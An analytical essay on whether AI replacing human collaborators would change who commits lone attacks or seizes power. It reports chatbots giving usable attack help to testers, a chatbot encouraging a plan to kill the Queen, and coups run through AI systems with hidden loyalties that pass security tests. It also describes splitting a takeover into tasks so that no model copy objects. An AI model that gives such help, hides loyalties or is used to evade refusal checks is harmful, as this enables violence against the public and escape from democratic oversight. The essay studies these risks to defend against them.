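*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want to do good but disagree about whether some initiative would be good. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. One example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits soon became the country's most hated pest.

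In their model, nobody knows an initiative's true value. Each person estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The group acts too often even though each person is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

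Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could compare their information, defer to a vote or an existing law, or ask why nobody else has gone ahead. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, rather than above zero.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support them, because many people who defied their contemporaries are now admired for it. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among people with access to the documents. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful acts of defiance may simply be more memorable than failures. They add that even if defiance has done more good than harm,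 the curse could still be real, because it may have offset excessive deference to authority.

This model predicts that the people who act will be those who most overestimate the good they can do. Nobody in it is ill or aggrieved, or wants to hurt anyone. That may describe some attackers, particularly the "caring-compelled" type who believes he has to stop other people's suffering. But a man taking revenge isn't trying to estimate the common good, so the model doesn't describe him.

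The model could include disorder by assuming that it makes a person's judgement less accurate. If disorder doubled the usual size of the error, the chance that one person goes ahead with a mildly bad initiative, worth −1, would rise from 16% to 31%, while the chance for a terrible one, worth −3, would rise about fiftyfold, from 0.13% to 6.7%. People with a disorder would then be heavily overrepresented among those who do the very worst things. However, Bostrom and colleagues do not make this assumption, and nobody has shown that disorder in general affects judgement in this way.

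The article also covers the reverse situation, in which one person can spoil something that needs everybody. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. Recruits in the first model can likewise stop a plan by refusing, whether the plan is good or bad. A plan that nine in ten people would support still fails 65% of the time if ten recruits must all agree. That is good when the plan is a massacre, but the same problem hinders people who organise resistance to a dictator.

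### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and that anybody could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. He argues that civilisation would probably not survive, because some people would want to destroy it even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

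Their possible motives include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions or mental illness, and curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people. The figure is a guess and would be hard to check, because almost nobody has ever had to choose whether to use such a weapon.

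Bostrom does not expect much from shrinking the residual, the people willing to use a new technology to devastate civilisation. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a technology will be, so the number of willing users it would take could be anything from one to many thousands. If that number is equally likely to fall within any of four successive powers of ten, halving the residual removes only roughly 7.5% of the risk, because halving is a change of 0.3 of a power of ten. Bostrom's own estimate of the reduction is 5% or 10%. Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to him, is more hopeful and proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation.

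Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those specialists could then make a real difference, if employers do it better than the army did with Ivins.

Most lone attackers probably don't belong to Bostrom's residual. The typical lone attack kills one person or nobody, and someone who wants to punish a former employer or frighten a minority usually has no wish to destroy civilisation. Mental illness is only one of the motives Bostrom lists. His argument would hold even if people with a disorder were no more violent than anyone else, so higher rates of disorder among lone attackers neither support nor weaken it.

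The recruitment model bears on Bostrom's argument because he distinguishes between weapons that one person could make in an afternoon and weapons that would take a team of five a year. Someone who needs a team of five must find four recruits. If 99 people in 100 would refuse to help devastate the world, the chance that four people picked at random would all agree is one in 100 million. Any technology that made the four unnecessary would remove that obstacle. But Bostrom also notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither was short of members. They did not pick people at random, so the real obstacle was much smaller than in this calculation.

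### Has AI replaced any helpers?

Attackers have begun to use AI. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe a notable rise that year in attackers using it to research and plan. In *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

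Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, gives a larger count. Its tracker lists more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. The list includes mass violence without a political motive, and some of the victims might have died even if the attacker had had no chatbot.

Neither count shows that AI is creating lone attackers. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* (2026) attributes most of the attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 to lone actors or small cells. If most attackers already work this way, most of those who use a popular new tool such as AI will too, even if the tool has no effect on whether they act alone.

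In January 2025 an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, killed himself in a vehicle that exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. The FBI described the case as the suicide of a combat veteran who was struggling with post-traumatic stress, so it is doubtful whether it was political violence.

The bombing of the Palm Springs fertility clinic that May is a better test, because it had a political or at least philosophical motive. Federal authorities said the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and they charged another man with sending him chemicals. If they were right, the chatbot had not made a human helper unnecessary.

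GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes two more cases from 2025. A man arrested for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks in New York claimed he had "used AI" to help make it, though this may not be accurate. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at his school had used AI to prepare and to draft a manifesto. He wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that he gave no political motive.

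In August 2026 police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack out of extremist beliefs. Police allege that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", according to ICCT, but the details are still secret. CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in the same month Massachusetts prosecutors said a teenager charged with killing two members of his family had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about doing so. Nobody has suggested that this crime was political, but violent people use chatbots for many of the same reasons whether or not they have a cause.

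None of these cases clearly shows one person doing what used to take a team. Lone attackers stabbed schoolchildren and blew up vehicles long before chatbots existed, so AI can't have been what made recruits unnecessary. According to the available accounts, it mostly served as a search engine or writing assistant. GNET cautions that it is difficult to determine what specific difference AI made in its examples. In a July 2026 report by DW, the German broadcaster, the researcher Rueben Dass similarly says that AI has not replaced humans but that lone actors now turn to it for support.

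AI can provide emotional as well as practical support. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had told a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend that he planned to kill the Queen, and its replies were encouraging. The judge who sentenced him found that he had been psychotic at the time. A human friend might have been alarmed and told somebody. In this case AI does seem to have filled a role normally filled by another person, though it provided approval rather than practical help.

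Groups also use AI. In interviews cited by ICCT, militants from the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Cambridge University researchers that they used chatbots a lot to improve their operations. If AI makes organised groups more capable at the same rate as individuals, lone attackers may not become a larger share of the threat.

### Can a chatbot refuse?

A recruit can refuse to help with a plan he finds repellent, and AI companies train their models to refuse too. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and about a third of the responses contained usable help. Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from four of the most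 popular chatbots.

Even a model that refuses most such requests is a weaker filter than a series of human recruits. Each recruit makes a separate judgement of the plan and of the man behind it. A single model applies the same training to every request, so any weakness in that training is present every time and for every user. A refused user also loses little, because he can try another model and has no reason to fear that his friends will find out from the first.

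The company that runs the AI model can still tell the police, and a report can stop a plan that a refusal would not. A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people. Dupré's (2026) *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* describes a Mother Jones magazine investigation that found the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. This finding comes from journalists, not the police. According to *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a report by the Czech news site Novinky.cz, OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months before the shooting, which counts as a refusal in the recruitment model, but had not alerted the police.

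## Would the same pattern appear among people who use AI to seize power?

One person can carry out an attack without anybody's consent, but nobody takes over a country without help. In 1859 Joshua Norton, a bankrupt San Francisco merchant, proclaimed himself Emperor of the United States. A few months later he ordered the army to clear the halls of Congress, and the army ignored him. AI might one day let someone like Norton give his orders to machines that obey. The idea that such a person would resemble today's lone attackers depends on four premises:

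1. Seizing power has always taken many collaborators.
2. Because collaborators can refuse, some dangerous people have never come to power.
3. AI could do the collaborators' work.
4. Lone attackers show what kind of people act when nobody else has to agree.

If all four are true, people who seize power with AI should be fixated, mentally disordered or devoted to idiosyncratic beliefs more often than people who seized power in the past.

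### Who holds the premises?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that taking power has depended on human supporters and that advanced AI could make them unnecessary. They describe three ways this might happen. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people later use, such as military robots that pass security tests and then take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that automating key state functions could reduce how much human cooperation a ruler needs to seize or consolidate power.

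Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of the second premise. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He fears a world with too few "fingers on the button", in which a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Here he is mainly describing what rulers can get done, and he says little about who becomes a ruler.

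Amodei also comes closest to the premise about lone attackers. He argues that the people now able to cause a plague are mostly disciplined experts with good careers, who rarely want to. The "disturbed loner" who does want to kill lacks the skill, and AI could give it to him. But his argument concerns mass killing, above all with biological weapons. He discusses seizing power separately and expects that danger to come from "larger and more established actors".

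The psychological part of the conclusion comes from a different source, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020), which argues that rulers' personalities matter a great deal and that advanced AI in the hands of a Hitler or a Stalin could be catastrophic. But Althaus and Baumann also think that such people often reach power already, with plenty of help, so they disagree with other parts of the argument.

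### Access to the strongest AI

The people best placed to seize power with AI are those who control the most capable systems. Amodei's list, in order of severity, is the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments with advanced AI, undemocratic governments with large data centres, and AI companies. Anyone who leads one of these has spent years persuading voters, superiors, investors or party colleagues to support them. By contrast, many of the lone actors Schuurman and Carthy studied had poor social skills.

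Political scientists build a similar assumption into the word "coup". Powell and Thyne's widely used definition, which *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) adopts, covers only attempts by the military or other elites within the state. The same paper notes that democracies now decay more often because elected leaders, who have won over millions of people, expand their own powers than because soldiers seize power.

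Cheap, widely available AI makes lone attacks easier but helps much less with lone takeovers. Systems that only a few companies can run today may become cheap, and thieves may copy others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers people who might direct AI to undermine human control, and finds it very uncertain how common such motives are and whether those who have them could act on them. By the time an outsider gets a powerful system, governments and large companies will probably have stronger ones. An attacker only has to get past one target's defences on one day, while someone who wants to rule has to overcome everybody who resists, including people with better AI.

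A better reply is that a few engineers, or even one, at an organisation that builds AI might be able to insert a hidden loyalty into a system. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, he is a much closer parallel than a lone attacker with a knife, because he had passed the army's vetting despite his mental illness. Selection by an organisation therefore doesn't guarantee stability. But one disputed case is weak evidence, and an employer that misses some unstable applicants may still turn away many others.

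### Attacking and ruling

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument about disturbed loners is that they may lack patience. Making a biological weapon could take months even with an AI guiding each step, and many of them are too erratic to keep at it. He considers this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and a single exception could kill millions.

His answer is persuasive for mass killing but less so for seizing power. A massacre is over in minutes or hours, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. A ruler has to keep holding off rivals, maintain supplies of money and electricity, and respond to things he did not foresee, and he can lose power after a few bad weeks.

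Lone attackers and people who seize power also have different motives. An attacker who wants to punish people or get their attention can do so with one act of violence. Many lone attackers expect to die or go to prison, so they don't need to plan for what happens afterward. John Hinckley shot President Reagan to impress the actress Jodie Foster and did not want to govern.

Some people combine strange beliefs with a desire to rule. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, ran for the Japanese parliament in 1990 with 24 of his followers, and all lost. He remained ambitious after the defeat. The sect later organised itself into ministries, like a government in waiting, and began making chemical weapons. But Asahara had thousands of devoted followers, so he is a poor model for a man nobody would join.

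AI could also supply the persistence that a ruler lacks. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises on diplomacy, military strategy and the economy. If AI systems could run a state from day to day, its ruler would have little to do except keep giving orders, which an erratic person might manage. If AI could replace a usurper's collaborators, it could probably do much of this work too, so the objection about patience would be weaker in that case. The objection about motive remains, because making it easier to rule does not make an angry man want to.

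### The disorders of attackers and the traits of tyrants

The condition most clearly more common among lone attackers than in the general public is schizophrenia, and there is weaker evidence for delusional disorder and autism. Althaus and Baumann fear something else. By "malevolent" they mean a person with a high level of at least some of four traits:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating people for one's own ends, with indifference to morality
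- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration
- psychopathy: callousness, boldness and a lack of guilt
- sadism: pleasure in other people's suffering

Neither schizophrenia nor autism is a form of any of these, and Althaus and Baumann say that autistic people are no more malevolent than average.

Studies of lone attackers are also badly suited to finding malevolent people. The best-known psychopathy checklist has two parts. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that the most dangerous people score high on the first part and low on the second. Such people have no reason to see a psychiatrist and are good at staying out of court, so they are seldom diagnosed. Researchers who rely on medical histories, press reports and court records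 would probably classify them as healthy.

The traits could still overlap. Althaus and Baumann cite surveys in which people with darker personalities were more willing to support or take part in political violence. That link is with political violence in general and doesn't show that such people are more likely to act alone. If anything, the little clinical evidence on militants suggests the opposite, since some of the ordinary militants in Merari's study had psychopathic tendencies and groups had still accepted them.

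Fixation and unusual beliefs may seem closer to what people fear in a ruler. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as absolutely certain of their beliefs, convinced that humanity divides into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willing to use any means. Their certainty resembles fixation, but a fanatic belongs to a movement, draws his identity from it and often submits to its leader. The essay estimates very roughly, mostly from surveys about support for violence, that between 500 million and a billion people hold fanatical views. A would-be ruler can find recruits if he shares a creed with even a small fraction of them, but not if his doctrine is his own, a case the essay discusses much less.

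### Did collaborators keep dangerous people out?

Althaus and Baumann doubt that people are good at recognising a malevolent leader. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Churchill acknowledged this, but added that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. President Truman also believed Stalin would keep his agreements. Conservative German politicians helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of the essay's writers lists these politicians' belief that they could "control" him among the causes of the Nazis' rise.

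Collaborators may even prefer a ruthless leader, because ambitious people want to be on the winning side, and someone reluctant to murder and betray is at a disadvantage in a revolution or a civil war. Althaus and Baumann point out that a hereditary monarch, or a ruler chosen by lot, is as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Fierce competition for power could produce rulers who are more likely to be malevolent.

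Strange beliefs haven't always put followers off either. Hong Xiuquan failed China's imperial examinations several times, had visions during a breakdown and concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus. He later led the Taiping Rebellion, in which more than twenty million people died.

This history has a large gap. Historians study Hong because people followed him, but nobody has counted the men with visions whom no one followed, and Norton is remembered only because people in San Francisco found him charming. We also can't tell from the rulers who took power how many others were stopped. Judgements of the rulers' personalities are uncertain too, since biographers look harder for cruelty in a man who killed millions, as Althaus and Baumann concede.

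The effect of removing collaborators would depend on whether they had favoured or avoided ruthless leaders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people could attempt a takeover. Ten are highly ruthless, and each of them is five times as likely to try as each of the other 90.

| How willing collaborators are to back a ruthless leader | Ruthless share of successful usurpers, with collaborators | Without collaborators |
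|---|---|---|
| Half as willing as to back anyone else | 22% | 36% |
| Equally willing | 36% | 36% |
| Twice as willing | 53% | 36% |

AI raises the share of usurpers who are ruthless if collaborators used to avoid ruthless leaders, and lowers it if they used to favour them. The number of ruthless usurpers could rise in either case, because anyone who tries to seize power no longer has to win people over.

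*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives another reason why the share might fall. If AI allowed a coup through clever manipulation with little bloodshed, people who would never order a massacre might be tempted to try. The essay concludes that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. Its main concern about them is that they would do much more harm than others if they succeeded.

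Collaborators can also accept a leader and later refuse his orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him and sent him to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. Such refusals sometimes work, but both of these came from soldiers after the leaders had risen to the top. AI that replaced soldiers would remove this limit on how rulers behave, though it's much less clear that it would change what sort of people they are.

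### Rejected, or no longer in need of anyone

If groups turn away disturbed and isolated people, those people will be more common among lone attackers than among group members. This explanation does not automatically apply to presidents or chief executives, because other people have repeatedly accepted them. A leader who replaces collaborators with AI does so because it is faster or cheaper, or because it makes plans easier to keep secret. The lone attackers most like this leader are those who could have joined a group but preferred to work alone. Nobody has studied them separately, but there is no reason to expect them to be especially disturbed.

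A powerful person can lose other people's consent, though. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament and the election commission. He later defended sending them to the commission by raising suspicions of electoral fraud. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had told him to have lawmakers dragged out of the chamber. The commander did not do this, and Yoon denied giving the order. Lawmakers voted within about three hours to end martial law, and the constitutional court removed Yoon from office the following April.

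Yoon had won his party's nomination and a national election, but when he declared martial law, too few people would act for him. With an army of obedient machines, he might have needed only the cooperation of their operators. AI would help most in a case like this, where a leader still has formal control but his own people will no longer follow him. They may have abandoned him because he is unpopular, corrupt, cruel, obsessed or ill. Even among the powerful, then, those who use AI to seize power would to some extent be people whom others had rejected, but most of them need not have anything psychologically wrong with them.

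### A weak claim and a strong one

These objections don't refute the weak claim that removing the need for consent widens the range of people who can seize power. The argument for it doesn't depend on research into lone attackers. If a plan used to fail whenever soldiers and officials refused to help, and machines can now do their work, some people who would have failed will succeed. Fanatics would benefit too, because their intolerance makes it hard for them to build broad coalitions.

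The evidence does not support the strong claim that people who seize power with AI will have the psychological profile of lone attackers, with more mental disorder, isolation, fixation and idiosyncratic belief than group attackers. Lone attackers differ from likely usurpers in their access, their aims and their reasons for acting alone. Most of the traits that make a ruler dangerous have also never been compared between lone and group attackers.

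Relying on AI to seize power may itself select for certain kinds of people. A comment in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that somebody who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because he can't easily also use people to keep it under control. A cautious person might be unwilling to stake his life on it, so those who went ahead would tend to be reckless or too trusting of AI. Althaus and Baumann associate psychopathy in particular with extreme risk-taking. This is speculative, and the effect would fade as AI became more reliable, but it is a more direct reason to expect unusual people than the comparison with lone attackers.

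### AI that refuses

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, one remedy is to have it refuse what they would have refused. Anthropic has tried to do this with its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, describes how it wants them to behave. The document notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people to cooperate, and it intends Claude's refusal to be a check, as those people's refusal could be. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, highlights a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

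The obvious weakness of relying on AI models to refuse is that whoever trains a model can train it differently. A general can't quickly change a reluctant soldier's conscience, but a company can retrain its model or use a version that never learned to refuse. Askell and colleagues say that Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is plainly too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is an early draft on very hard questions. That is reasonable, but it leaves the safeguard under the control of some of the people it is meant to restrain. An article in Lawfare raises a similar objection to the word "constitution", because a real one divides power and limits the ruler, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do.

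Even a model that nobody has tampered with must be able to identify illegitimate orders. Askell and colleagues suggest asking whether power is gained by a fair process, whether it remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the action is open or concealed. These questions are sensible, but even experienced people struggle with them. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that arises when a senior American commander disobeys an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home. A leader can also break a takeover into hundreds of ordinary tasks, such as drafting a decree or reassigning a guard unit, and give each to a different copy of the model, so that no copy has enough information to object.

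Training a model to refuse more readily creates a different danger. If an army depends on a company's AI, and the AI can refuse orders from an elected government, the company gains a veto over that government. A dishonest company could make the AI secretly loyal to itself and claim that the AI refuses orders on ethical grounds.

Refusals by machines may also go unnoticed. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the third man in line carried out the order. The refusals caused a public outcry that helped force Nixon to resign. An AI's refusal might appear only in a log that the leader controls. For now, Askell and colleagues want Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because they do not yet trust its judgement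 enough. Their caution is reasonable, since a model could be mistaken or deceived, but it means that Claude can refuse an order without being free to alert the public, as a human could.

### Several people's approval

The other remedy is to make rules that still require some people's consent. For example, several officials might have to give approval before a drone army could operate at home. Amodei suggests that such oversight may have to involve branches of government other than the executive.

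During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, and its exhausted captain reportedly wanted to fire. By the usual account, three officers had to agree and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused, though historians dispute the details. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether military AI can leave room for this kind of disobedience. It suggests that countries might do best to insist that their adversaries also keep people in charge of their weapons.

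Rules like this fail if the approvers are not really independent. Nixon's order went through because he could keep asking the next official until one agreed. A leader who appoints and dismisses the approvers can likewise replace those who refuse until he has every signature.

Approvers can also depend on the same equipment. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares dividing control over computing to the old practice of dividing armed force among rival bodies so that none can take over. It adds that this works only if no single coalition can block every means of recovery. Suppose a court, a legislature and a military council can each order the shutdown of an AI-run army, but all three orders go through the same data centre. Whoever controls the data centre can block all three. Mathematicians call a set that includes at least one component from every path a "hitting set", and designers need to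 ensure that no plausible group of conspirators controls one.

Approval can also become a formality. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes officials who keep their power to sign while machines determine which options reach them. An official who has thirty seconds to judge an AI's recommendation and no other source of information provides very little oversight. In other cases, the requirement for approval never applied to the person at the top. American nuclear crews work in pairs so that nobody can launch a weapon alone, but the president needs no one's agreement to order a strike.

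The more approvals a rule requires, the more easily one person can block a legitimate response to an invasion, so governments will want exceptions for emergencies. But would-be autocrats tend to declare emergencies, and could then use those exceptions. A rule covering only the use of force inside the country would interfere less with defending it in a war and still deal with the most obvious way of seizing power.

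### Vetting the person

An AI that can refuse judges a request, and an approver usually judges a decision, so neither is well placed to notice a change in the person making it, as close colleagues might. Althaus and Baumann would therefore like to screen candidates for powerful positions directly. They admit that current tests of dark traits rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can fake. They hope for measures that are harder to manipulate, perhaps based on brain activity, but these don't exist yet.

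Screening is at least more practical here than it is for lone attackers, because so few people have access. Suppose 1,000 people are candidates for positions of control over the strongest AI, and 20 of them are malevolent. A test that is right 95% of the time would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980. More than a quarter of those flagged (19 of 68) would be malevolent. If a whole country were screened for future attackers, almost everyone flagged would be harmless, even with a far more accurate test.

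The 49 would lose a job rather than their liberty, which some people would accept when so much is at stake. But somebody has to run the test and decide who must take it. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could use such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths, and a malevolent ruler would have a strong motive to do so.
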